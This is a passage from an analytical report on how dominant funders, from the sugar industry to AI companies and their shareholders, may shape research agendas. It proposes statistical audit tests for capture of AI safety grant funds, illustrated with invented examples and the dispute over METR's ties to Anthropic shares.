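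In an earlier study, Fabbri's team found that 40% of the projects sponsored by food companies looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% looked at highly processed food. These figures suggest that companies steer attention away from their products, but they would be more convincing next to the same count for independent projects. Some other studies have found no significant shift in academic priorities. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that researchers who answer surveys may not notice what has influenced them, which weakens both kinds of result.

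Internal documents are better evidence because they record what companies planned. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) draws on 319 documents from the files of a chemist who advised the sugar industry's research foundation. By 1950 the foundation knew that sugar damaged teeth. In its annual report that year, it wrote that its dental research aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake".

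In 1966 the US National Institute of Dental Research, a public funder, began planning a programme to end tooth decay within a decade. The next year its advisory council named changes to diet as one of three main areas for research. In 1968 the sugar foundation appointed a president who had recently run the institute's research grants. The foundation then held its own panel on tooth decay. Kearns and colleagues list nine members of the institute's steering committee, eight of whom took part in the foundation's panel.

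In late 1969 the foundation sent the institute a report on research priorities. Kearns and colleagues compared it line by line with the institute's first request for proposals, issued in 1971, and found that the institute had copied or paraphrased 78% of the industry's report. The request covered fluoride, ways to make mouth bacteria less harmful, and food additives to counter the effects of sugar. It left out research on how to get people to eat less sugar.

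This case is closer to the position of an AI safety fund than the drug trials are. The sugar industry influenced a public programme through advice and personal contacts, without funding its grants, so a list of the institute's donors would not have revealed the influence.

The 78% figure doesn't measure how much the industry changed the institute's plans. The institute's scientists had already studied enzymes and vaccines against tooth decay in the 1960s, and its staff had joined the industry's panel shortly before the report arrived. Some of the copied text may therefore have contained the institute's own ideas. Such overlap is a weaker explanation for why diet, a main research area in 1967, had narrowed to food additives by 1971. But Kearns and colleagues relied on one archive and could not interview the people involved.

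### Results that never appear

A funder can also affect what the public learns by ending a project early. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) uses internal documents to reconstruct a rat experiment at the University of Birmingham that the sugar foundation began funding in 1968. Early results suggested that sugar raised blood fat levels through its effect on gut bacteria, and hinted at a link between sugar and bladder cancer.

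In August 1970 the lead researcher reported that the experiment needed about 18 more weeks, about 12 of them beyond the funding already approved. The foundation had supported the experiment for 27 months, but an executive rated its value as "nil" and the foundation stopped funding it. Kearns and colleagues could find no published results, and they don't know why. The lead researcher may have failed to find another funder, or may have finished the work and been unable to publish it. The foundation knew that he had no replacement funding, so ending its support at least made publication less likely.

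In AI, the clearest examples concern companies' own employees. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure et al., 2025) found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. It suggests that the company may be holding back papers for competitive reasons, or that its focus has moved from research to products. Employees have much less freedom than outside researchers, so neither example shows that a grant would silence its recipient.

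### Scientists who already agreed

In 1965 the sugar foundation paid Harvard nutrition scientists to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), another study of the foundation's internal documents, found that the foundation set the review's objective, supplied some of the articles and received drafts. In the review, the scientists blamed fat and cholesterol, played down the evidence against sugar and did not disclose the foundation's funding.

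Two historians, David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, disputed that the sugar industry's money had determined the review's conclusion. According to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), the Harvard scientists had just completed a study, funded by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The result dismayed the dairy industry. The sugar industry offered the scientists money to write the review after learning of these findings.

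Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018) that the scientists' earlier beliefs were irrelevant because the review had applied a double standard to the evidence against sugar. Johns and Oppenheimer answered that nobody had shown the review would have been different without the sugar money. They added that reviews in the 1960s commonly mixed published findings with their authors' opinions.

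The historians have the better case that the money may not have changed the scientists' minds. Researchers who were already convinced that fat was to blame might well have been harsher on a rival theory without being paid. But the industry didn't need to change their minds to influence the review, because it chose the experts who would write it and gave them some of their reading. Doctors who read the review had no way of knowing this.

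AI safety funders face the same problem when they consult an expert with company ties. Even if the expert is sincere, the company may have made them more prominent than experts who disagree.

### Company money in AI research

The best-known count of company funding in AI is now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could determine it for 33 of those who had published on AI ethics, and 19 of these 33 (58%) had received research money or awards from a large technology company at some point in their careers. Another 16 had given too little information online, so the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

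The share was also 58% among all professors who worked on AI, so the count is not evidence that companies singled out those who studied ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla think company money distorts research whether or not anyone intends it to, and they do not claim that the companies were trying to influence academics.

They also counted jobs at the companies and support during graduate school. By that broader measure, 32 of the 33 had a financial tie. That leaves only one person for comparison, so the effect of ties is very difficult to study.

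A later study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), covered more papers but used a narrower definition. It checked about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences for acknowledgements of company funding. The share of papers with such acknowledgements rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when the data end. These figures are a lower limit because they exclude unacknowledged funding, and they predate most of the industry's recent growth.

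Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or nonprofit funding and 2% of those with no listed funder. Company-funded research therefore had more influence than its share of papers suggests. The companies may have picked the strongest teams, or their money may have paid for larger experiments, and either could explain the difference without the funding having changed anyone's conclusions.

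#### Undisclosed ties in a neighbouring field

The most detailed recent evidence is about social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It looked for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough to require disclosure under the journal's rules.

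They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but readers could identify a company link in only 20%. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Academic editors with ties had handled about a third of the articles the team could check. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs and found that published acknowledgements and companies' lists of awards showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If AI safety is similar, a funder that relies on public disclosures will badly underestimate its advisers' ties to companies.

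The definition is broad, however. A past collaboration with a Microsoft employee counts as a tie even if the article is about Twitter. Leading experts are also the most likely to have ties. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie, perhaps because companies seek out prominent researchers or because access to company data helps researchers become prominent. A journal that accepted only editors without ties would have had fewer experienced candidates.

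Articles with company ties were also unusually common in research on why people share false information and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This fits the worry that companies direct attention to their users instead of their products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the ties changed researchers' priorities or the companies chose researchers whose priorities already suited them.

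### What company safety researchers study

Strauss and colleagues compared the topics of generative AI papers from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to harms from AI products already in use. The table shows some of their counts, with each paper divided among its authors' institutions. Percentages are shares of each group's generative AI papers.

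| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and spam | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| All eight topics searched | 217 (6%) | 67 (4%) |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks, partly because of commercial incentives, but the counts support a weaker claim. Universities also gave the topics little attention. The companies were twice as likely as universities to study hallucinations and coding errors, which they had a commercial reason to do because customers want accurate answers. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

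Access explains part of the pattern. Company researchers can work directly on unreleased models, so they naturally study how to train and test models. But companies also have the best records of how people use their products, so if access were the only cause, we would expect them to publish more research on misinformation, not less. Companies may do that research and keep the results private to avoid lawsuits. If so, a count of published papers understates how much they study misinformation.

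Whether the pattern is a bias also depends on the standard used to judge it. Strauss and colleagues think the field pays too much attention to speculative future dangers, and they count alignment work as part of that imbalance. A fund set up to prevent an AI catastrophe would probably welcome that work.

#### Policy groups

Evidence about policy groups is weaker. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that civil society groups need steady, independent money to keep their expertise and act as watchdogs over AI. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure what happens when these groups' funders change.

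A researcher could measure the effect of funding by comparing groups' public comments on AI bills before and after they took money from a company or a large foundation. Comments from groups that received no such money would show how opinions were shifting anyway. The researcher would also need to record the bills on which a group said nothing, since a group that wanted to keep a donor might avoid the subject.

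### Separating selection from change

To tell whether money changes people, a study has to follow the same researchers over time. Suppose 40% of one research group's papers deal with harms from AI products, compared with 60% of papers by similar researchers elsewhere. A company then funds the first group, and three years later the shares are 30% and 55%.

The money may have caused 5 percentage points of the final 25-point gap between the funded and unfunded researchers. The other 20 points existed before the company paid anyone, so they reflect selection, but a study that looked only at the final figures might attribute them to the money too. The 5-point estimate is the difference between the two groups' declines in interest in the topic, which were 10 points among the funded researchers and 5 among the unfunded. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the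 money.

A study of whether funding changes research has to record researchers' topics before they learn what the funder wants. If it starts when they apply, those who have already switched topics to improve their chances will seem to have preferred the new topics all along. The people who classify the papers should not know who paid for them. The study also needs CVs or private disclosures, since public records may miss most of the money.

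Comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, as in the studies of training programmes proposed earlier, would deal with selection more directly, but the funder would have to share its scores. Random selection among good applicants would be better still. Neither method would detect whether people change their plans before applying to suit the funder's stated preferences, because winners and losers would both have changed theirs.

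Interviews with researchers could help explain how the source of money changes their work. *The 'snowball effect'*, a study of alcohol industry funding early in researchers' careers, notes that little research exists on how people decide whether to seek company money. Interviews could reveal pressures that don't appear in a list of papers, although researchers may not notice every influence on them.

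None of the studies described here compares AI safety grants from different funders. The drug trials also tested a product that could do well or badly, and most AI safety research has no such product. It is less obvious what result an AI company would want from research on its models. A serious flaw could embarrass the company, but finding it early could also save it from an expensive accident. Coefficient is even less like a drug company, because it has no drug or AI model to sell. If it influences research, the more likely reason is that people want its grants.

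Coefficient would be a good place to test this, because its 2025 guide to technical grants marked some topics as favourites. If Coefficient kept its rankings of applicants, outside researchers could use them to make the near-miss comparison. They could also compare what applicants worked on before and after the guide came out, and check whether similar researchers who never applied shifted in the same way.

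## Tests for capture in a grant portfolio

An auditor tests for capture by comparing the grants a fund made with those it would probably have made without a dominant actor's influence. The second set can't be observed, so the auditor estimates it in several ways and checks whether the estimates agree. Some tests need only public records, but the most informative ones need the fund's own files.

| Test | Data needed | Who has the data |
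|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Yearly totals for every funder | Mostly public, partly guesswork |
| Look-through share | The donors behind each fund and what they own | The donors and the funds |
| Topic mix | Grants and applications, sorted by subject | Grants are often public, applications rarely |
| Connected applicants | Scores, decisions and ties for everyone who applied | The fund |
| Blind re-review | Full proposals, including rejected ones | The fund |
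| Rerun without some evaluators | Each evaluator's scores | The fund |
| Change over time | Dated grants and dated events | Partly public |

### Building a list of grants

Trace is probably the most complete public database of AI safety grants. Manifund launched it in August 2026 because, according to *Announcing Trace*, no existing list was comprehensive enough. By 1 November it covered $3.5 billion in AI safety funding from more than 800 funders. It combines funders' own lists with tax filings and recipients' announcements, and anyone can download the data.

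Manifund's *Trace* database warns that AI assigned most of its subject labels, some of which may be wrong, and that some totals for funders that don't report their grants are guesses. For the multi-donor fund AISTOF, *Trace* itemises only 9% of an estimated $47 million. The records also change. Manifund saw the 2025 total for one of Coefficient Giving's funds fall from $97 million to $85 million within weeks, apparently because Coefficient had redated or reclassified some grants. An auditor should therefore save a dated copy before calculating anything.

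The large grants missing from Coefficient's public lists are a bigger problem. In autumn 2026, the lists showed $287 million in AI-related grants for the year so far, but left out at least $240 million for Resolution, Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Most of the missing money pays for technical research, so anyone who sorted the public lists by subject would badly underestimate Coefficient's spending on technical research.

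Funders can have good reasons for privacy. Longview Philanthropy reports on its private funds only to donors, which allows it to support confidential projects. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund could leave a much larger gap in the records, because Anthropic is setting it up as a wholly owned company. A nonprofit foundation would have to file public tax returns, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, but Anthropic can choose what to disclose. It has said it will report on the fund's activities.

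Records of rejected applications are even harder to find. Most funders don't publish even the totals, though the grantmaking.ai funding round published some. It received 581 applications, its reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. An auditor would want to know how those projects differed from the 33 that were funded, which the totals don't show.

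### Concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares:

> index = (share of funder 1)² + (share of funder 2)² + … + (share of the last funder)²

Squaring gives the largest shares most of the weight. A funder with all the money scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal funders score 5 × 20², or 2,000. The table applies the formula to all thirteen funders in Manifund's bulletin. Together, they had given or expected to give $566 million in 2025 and $1,852 million in 2026.

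| Funder | 2025 share | Squared | 2026 share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 72.2% | 5,218 | 54.0% | 2,916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0% | 0 | 13.5% | 182 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 10.6% | 112 | 10.8% | 117 |
| Macroscopic | 5.3% | 28 | 5.4% | 29 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | 5.4% | 29 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 6.2% | 38 | 3.5% | 12 |
| Seven smaller funders | 5.7% | 11 | 7.5% | 13 |
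| Index | | about 5,400 | | about 3,300 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. That number rises from 1.8 in 2025 to 3 in 2026.

Both years are far above the usual warning level. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which regulators use to judge mergers, calls a market highly concentrated above 1,800 and treats a rise of more than 100 points as significant. But those thresholds concern competition between companies, and nobody has tested what level of concentration leads to worse grants.

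The result also depends on which funders the auditor counts and how much the auditor assumes they give. Without Astralis, Lightcone Commons, AISTOF, BlueDot Impact and the GTR AI Safety Fund, the 2026 index would be about 4,100. If the OpenAI Foundation gave only the $130 million it was finalising in June, instead of the $250 million that Manifund expects, the index for all thirteen funders would be about 3,600. The 2025 figure is probably a little too high, because Astralis gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months and Manifund has no figure for how much of that was given in 2025.

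Applying the same formula to recipients gives very different results. SFF's 2025 round scores only about 240 across its 88 listed projects, even though one donor, Jaan Tallinn, paid for all of it. A long and varied list of grantees is therefore weak evidence of how many donors fund them.

### Tracing the money to its source

The concentration index can fall while a field becomes more dependent on AI companies. Including the OpenAI Foundation lowers the 2026 index from about 4,200 to 3,300, but the foundation's wealth consists mainly of a stake in one AI company.

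The look-through share is designed to catch this. An auditor lists a fund's donors, estimates how much of each donor's money comes from the source in question, and adds up the results:

> look-through share = sum over donors of (donor's share of the fund's money × part of that donor's money that comes from the source)

If money passes through more than one intermediary, the original donors' share of the final budget is the product of the shares at each step. A company's staff might supply 60% of one fund's money, and that fund might supply half of a second fund's budget. The second fund then gets 30% of its money from the company's staff, even if none of them appears on its list of donors.

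The invented figures below show a field that grows from two funders to five.

| Funder | Year 1 | Year 3 | Part that comes from shares in AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60M | $60M | 0% |
| B | $40M | $40M | 100% |
| C | – | $40M | 75% |
| D | – | $30M | 100% |
| E | – | $30M | 80% |

The field depends more on AI company shares in year 3 than in year 1, even though the concentration index improves, falling from 5,200 to 2,150. The shares supply $40 million of the $100 million in year 1 and $124 million of the $200 million in year 3, so the look-through share rises from 40% to 62%. If the shares then lost half their value and donors cut their giving in proportion, the field would lose 31% of its budget.

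There is no standard warning level for a company's look-through share, so a fund has to choose one before calculating the share. A reasonable choice is the share the fund could lose without cancelling the projects that examine that company. A look-through share that rises as the number of donors grows also deserves attention, because the longer donor list may give false reassurance.

Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient, also pays for $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round and planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Moving that $34 million to Coefficient's row raises the 2026 index only from about 3,300 to 3,500, because Coefficient was already so large. The combined row slightly overstates Moskovitz's share, since Coefficient has other donors too.

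A shared funder can matter more for a single grantee. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reports that, in an earlier round, it and a separate programme called Lightspeed Grants used different evaluators but had similar applicants, and that Tallinn was the largest funder of both. A grantee that won support from both could truthfully say that two panels had chosen it, but it would still have depended largely on one person's money.

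The look-through share measures exposure, so it can't show whether anyone used their influence. It also treats money from a donor who sold every share years ago the same as money from one who still holds shares and gains when the company does well. An auditor should record past and present holdings separately, a distinction that matters in the dispute over the evaluation group METR.

### Comparing topics

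If a dominant actor influences a fund, some subjects will probably receive less money than they deserve. The auditor needs a standard for judging how much they deserve, and three are available.

The simplest test compares the subjects of grants with the subjects of all eligible proposals. If a quarter of eligible proposals concern a subject but only a tenth of the grants do, the fund either judged those proposals weaker or rejected them for another reason. This comparison misses researchers who never proposed the subject because they had read the funder's list of preferred subjects.

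A ranking by experts avoids that problem if the experts are independent. An auditor who picked the most cited researchers would mostly find people with company ties. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, companies published fewer generative AI papers than universities (1,527 compared with 3,578), but the company papers had 52% more citations in total. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers increasingly cite one another and cite unfunded work less. Experts should therefore come from several fields and rank the subjects before they see the fund's grants.

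The auditor can also compare the fund with others that don't have the same ties. Astralis is one possible comparison, because it says it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. But it concentrates on Asia and Europe, so some differences in its grants would reflect that focus. Coefficient could be another, but a fund that copies Coefficient's choices will match it whether or not those choices are good.

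#### Listing what a company would prefer to leave alone

A more targeted version of the test starts with a list of subjects the dominant actor would rather see unfunded. The auditor should write this list before looking at the grants, because almost any portfolio has gaps and it is easy to find one that looks suspicious afterwards.

Lawsuits are one source of ideas, since plaintiffs have no reason to protect the company. Strauss and colleagues cite cases over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers. *Brainrot* (2026) adds addiction and the loss of skills among people who rely on AI, and connects the neglect of these harms to companies' influence over what counts as AI safety. Strauss and colleagues found 22 papers on how AI influences behaviour, none of which studied addiction or relationships with chatbots.

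A fund for preventing catastrophes can reasonably ignore most of those subjects, so its list has to come from its own aims. Tallinn's published priorities for SFF would be a good starting point. They include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, certification of data centres, committees with a veto, and off-switches. Most of these would restrict AI companies, and Tallinn supports them despite owning part of Anthropic. If SFF repeatedly neglected them, its grants would conflict with its funder's stated wishes.

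To measure a gap, the auditor compares the subject's share of the portfolio with its share of work elsewhere. In the study by Strauss and colleagues, universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but 5.9 for every company paper on medical settings (53 to 9). The companies therefore published about 40% as many medical papers as they would have at the overall ratio.

Such counts depend on how the documents are sorted. The medical count came from a search for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", and only 26% of the papers it found were about safety or reliability. For finance, the figure was 18%. A keyword search of grant titles could go wrong in the same way, so a person who doesn't know which fund made each grant should check a sample by hand.

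### Comparing connected and unconnected applicants

A captured fund may favor applicants with ties to the dominant actor. An auditor first has to define a tie, for example as a job, grant or mentor from that actor in the past five years. The auditor can then compare acceptance rates between applicants with and without ties who received similar scores.

Raw acceptance rates can be misleading. Suppose 100 connected and 100 unconnected people apply, and the fund accepts half of those with high scores and a tenth of those with low scores, regardless of their ties. If 70 of the connected applicants have high scores but only 30 of the unconnected ones do, the fund will accept 38% of the connected applicants and 22% of the unconnected ones, entirely because of the difference in scores.

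If connected and unconnected applicants with equal scores are funded at similar rates, that may clear the people who made the final decisions, but not the evaluators who gave the scores. If the evaluators scored connected applicants too generously, comparing applicants with equal scores hides the bias. An auditor should therefore check both the decisions and the scores.

Decisions that depart from the scores deserve separate attention. After Kazakhstan's 2017 call for research grants, some projects with mediocre expert scores received grants while others with high scores got nothing. Some members of the councils that made the decisions had applied for money themselves, according to *Negotiating science funding*. In SFF's 2026 round, the company that runs the process dropped some grants that the evaluators had recommended. It says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame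 public debate about AI. Such a rule could be used against calls for violence or against harsh critics of AI companies, so an auditor would have to read the dropped proposals to see what it excluded.

#### How many applicants the test needs

Small funders rarely have enough applicants to detect a difference. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

> applicants per group = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

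Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To distinguish a 20% acceptance rate from a 30% one, a fund needs 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 applicants in each group.

SFF had about 200 applications in 2026. Even if exactly half came from connected applicants, the test could reliably detect only a gap at least as wide as 20% versus 38%. The Long-Term Future Fund once received 878 applications in a year, which would have been enough if at least a third of the applicants were connected. Smaller funds could combine several years of data or pool their records, but they would have to use the same definition of a tie.

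#### Comparing reviewers of the same proposal

A better design compares the scores that different reviewers give the same proposal. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026), in *Homophily in grant evaluations*, did this with 37,073 applications to the European Research Council, which funds basic research. About four panel members scored each proposal, and each of them scored many proposals. This allowed the researchers to separate four parts of a score:

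> score = quality of the proposal + leniency of the reviewer + effect of a tie + error

For example, one reviewer might give a proposal 4 points and another 3. If the first typically scores half a point higher than the second, leniency explains half a point of the difference, and the remaining half point is the estimated effect of the tie plus error.

When reviewers shared both citizenship and country of work with an applicant, they scored the project 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale. Sharing a gender raised the score by only 0.02 points. Shared interests did not seem to explain the result, which hardly changed after the researchers accounted for similar research topics and past co-authors. Better information did not explain it well either, because reviewers who know more about an applicant should give more very high and very low scores, and these reviewers mainly gave more high ones.

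An AI safety fund could run the same test with ties to an AI company in place of citizenship. It should also check whether reviewers with ties to a company give lower scores than other reviewers do to proposals to examine that company. If the difference between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal has a standard deviation of about 1 point, detecting an effect of 0.16 points would take about 290 proposals, while detecting one of half a point would take about 30. A small fund could therefore detect a strong bias, but not a subtle one.

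The method works for scores but not for joint decisions, because each proposal gets only one joint decision. In the European study, an extra panel member who shared the average applicant's citizenship and country of work was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of funding, compared with an overall chance of 14%. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub treat this as a correlation, since stronger applicants might face panels with more of their compatriots by chance.

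A fund with only one reviewer per proposal can adjust for differences it has recorded. Severin, Martins and colleagues (2020), in *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, adjusted 38,250 Swiss reviews for research topic and for the applicants' age, nationality and institution. But a fund can't adjust for differences in quality that nobody recorded.

### Blind reviews and reruns

An auditor can also arrange a blind re-review. The fund removes names, employers and past funding from a sample of accepted and rejected proposals, and reviewers without ties to the dominant actor choose which ones they would fund.

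The new reviewers will often disagree with the fund, because reviewers disagree about most proposals, so the auditor looks at whether the disagreements lean in one direction. Suppose the auditor makes 20 pairs, each with a rejected proposal to inspect AI companies and a funded proposal on another subject. If the new reviewers chose at random, they would prefer the inspection about 10 times. A result of 16 or more for either side would happen by chance about 1% of the time, so 16 or more preferences for the rejected inspections would be a clear warning.

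The new reviewers can still be wrong, because without names they can't consider an applicant's track record, which may be why the fund said no. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub suggest scoring the project without names and the person separately, which would let an auditor see whether the disagreement is about the project or the person. AI safety is also small enough that reviewers may recognise a team from its idea. Reviewers from outside the field are less likely to recognise anyone, but they know less about what would work.

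A rerun keeps the original scores and removes some evaluators. In the earlier example of the S-process with separate budgets, evaluators A and B split $300,000 equally between projects X and Z. If A turns out to have a tie to X, the auditor can give the whole budget to B and run the process again. B would fully fund Z and then Y, and X would get nothing.

The rerun shows that grant X depended on evaluator A, but not why. A may have favoured a friend or been the only person who understood the project. The auditor should therefore also remove evaluators without ties, one at a time. A warning is justified if removing the evaluators with ties changes the results much more than removing the others, and in a direction the dominant actor would dislike.

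The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could test a track's influence properly by rerunning the allocation without it. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) uses information from that year's round to recommend grants beyond Tallinn's budget, so the evaluators' scores remain usable after a round ends. Outsiders can only subtract a track's recommendations from the results. Subtracting the Freedom Track's would leave 17 of the 88 listed projects with nothing and cut MIRI's $1.6 million to $46,000. But this exaggerates the track's influence, because the other evaluators could have given more to the same projects in a real rerun. Outsiders also can't check every evaluator for ties, since three of the twelve chose to remain anonymous.

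### Changes after a gift or a share sale

If a gift, a new board member or a share sale influences a fund, the fund's grants should change afterwards. The auditor can compare several years of its grants, from before and after the event, with those of funds the event didn't affect. This is the same method used to compare funded and unfunded researchers.

SFF's 2026 round shows why a comparison is necessary. Moskovitz, the new second funder, paid for 46% of the main round. The Main Track evaluators' share of the recommended money fell from 44% to 21%, while the Freedom Track's rose from 41% to 49%. These changes may not be due to Moskovitz, because the number of applications also rose by about two thirds, and how much money each track directs depends partly on how much its evaluators want to fund. A track's share also differs from the share that went to its subject, because evaluators often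 support projects from outside their own track.

A test can also mislead if the event is chosen after looking at the grants. A fund may receive dozens of gifts and appoint several board members in a few years, so some change in its grants will follow one of them by chance. Anthropic's stock market listing is a rare opportunity to choose the event in advance. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so a fund that expects their money can save its scores, rejections and topic counts now. This baseline will still be imperfect if the fund has already begun choosing projects it thinks the new donors will like.

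#### Grantees who criticise

Loss of funding after public criticism is a more direct sign of pressure. The auditor lists grantees who criticised the dominant actor, checks that the criticism came before the funding decision, and compares their renewal rate with that of other grantees.

Suppose a fund renews 24 of 30 grantees who said nothing about the company and 3 of 6 who criticised it. The difference between 80% and 50% is suspicious but could be due to chance. If nine of the 36 grantees lost their funding for reasons unrelated to criticism, there would be a 15% chance that at least three of them were critics. With so few cases, the auditor has to read the files to judge whether criticism affected the decisions.

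In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher because of public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Such a case belongs on an auditor's list, but it would count as a sign of capture only if the statements had criticised a dominant actor. A fund whose grantees never criticise a dominant actor would pass this test, even if they were silent because they feared losing their grants.

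### An audit of one invented fund

Suppose a fund gives away $20 million a year to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and names outside inspections of AI companies as one of its priorities. It received 200 applications last year and approved 40. An auditor wants to know whether the fund favours the interests of AI company X. Before looking at the data, the auditor chooses the tests and sets a limit of one third for the look-through share.

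| Test | Result | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Six donors give 20%, 20%, 20%, 15%, 15% and 10%, for an index of 1,750 | No |
| Look-through share | 60% of the money comes from shares in X | Yes |
| Topic mix | 50 of 200 applications propose inspections, but only 4 of 40 grants pay for them | Yes |
| Connected applicants | The fund accepted 15 of 60 with ties to X and 25 of 140 without | No |
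| Blind re-review | New reviewers prefer the rejected inspection in 16 of 20 pairs | Yes |
| Rerun without the three evaluators who own shares in X | Inspections rise from 4 grants to 5 | No |
| Change over time | Inspections were 11% of grants before X's shareholders began donating and 10% after | No |

The look-through share is high because two of the 20% donors and one of the 15% donors have all their wealth in X, and the remaining 20% donor has a quarter of its wealth there. The high share shows that the fund is vulnerable, but not how it chose its grants.

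The topic gap is unlikely to be a coincidence. A fund that picked 40 of the 200 proposals at random would approve 10 inspection proposals on average, and would approve 4 or fewer only about 1% of the time. Differences in quality probably don't explain the gap either, because the blind reviewers didn't judge the inspection proposals to be weaker.

The result for connected applicants gives little reassurance. The fund accepted 25% of applicants with ties to X and 18% of those without, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −6 to 20 percentage points. The fund might slightly disfavour connected applicants or strongly favour them, so this test neither supports nor contradicts the others.

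Running several tests also raises the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor runs five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23%. Here two different tests flag the same subject, which the fund itself calls a priority, so chance is a poor explanation. Chance would be more plausible if the auditor had tried dozens of subjects and reported only this one.

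The two warnings suggest that the fund undervalues inspections, but the new donors and the evaluators' shares don't seem to be the cause. The gap existed before the donors arrived and remains when the evaluators who own shares are removed from the calculation. Excluding those evaluators from future decisions would therefore change little.

The auditor should next find out where the evaluators got their estimates for the 46 rejected inspections. If most of the evaluators relied on X's staff to estimate the chance that an inspection would work, the fund could be captured even if no one had a financial stake in the result. But if they relied on earlier inspections that had failed, they may have known something that the blind reviewers didn't.

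An outsider could not have made this comparison, because the public list would show four inspections among 40 grants but not that a quarter of the applicants had proposed them. Private grants could distort even that count. If the fund had also paid for five confidential inspections, the true figure would be 9 out of 45, or 20%, and much of the gap between applications and grants would disappear.

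## The dispute over METR's funding and Anthropic shares

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI companies, including Anthropic, are on track to lose control of their systems. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass used public information to argue that METR can't judge Anthropic independently, because the philanthropy behind METR's funding owns Anthropic shares (Bass, 2026).

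According to Bass, Dustin Moskovitz put the Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, where their value grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and came to make up most of the portfolio. Bass wrote that many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did, and would have more to spend on METR if Anthropic thrived. He said METR was on Anthropic's payroll and called for Congress to investigate. The post soon had nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify the post's claims.

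| Link in the chain | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit holds Moskovitz's Anthropic shares | Documented | Moskovitz and Cari Tuna both say so |
| The shares are worth more than $7 billion | Estimated | An upper limit on the size of the stake |
| They make up most of Good Ventures' assets | Estimated | Probably untrue in September, possibly true since |
| Coefficient Giving recommends almost all of the couple's grants | Documented | Press reporting |
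| Good Ventures or Coefficient funds METR | Unknown | METR's donor list names neither but is incomplete |
| People connect METR, Coefficient and Anthropic | Documented | Holden Karnofsky's jobs and marriage |
| Anthropic gives METR free access to its models | Documented | METR says so |
| These ties have softened METR's findings | Disputed | METR's reviews, which both sides can cite |

### What the shares are worth

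Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that he and his wife, Tuna, moved the stake into a "non-profit vehicle" in early 2025. Tuna said they did so to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025 and later put its size at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. In May 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion. Bass's figure of $7.7 billion is 0.8% of that, so he treated an upper limit as the actual value.

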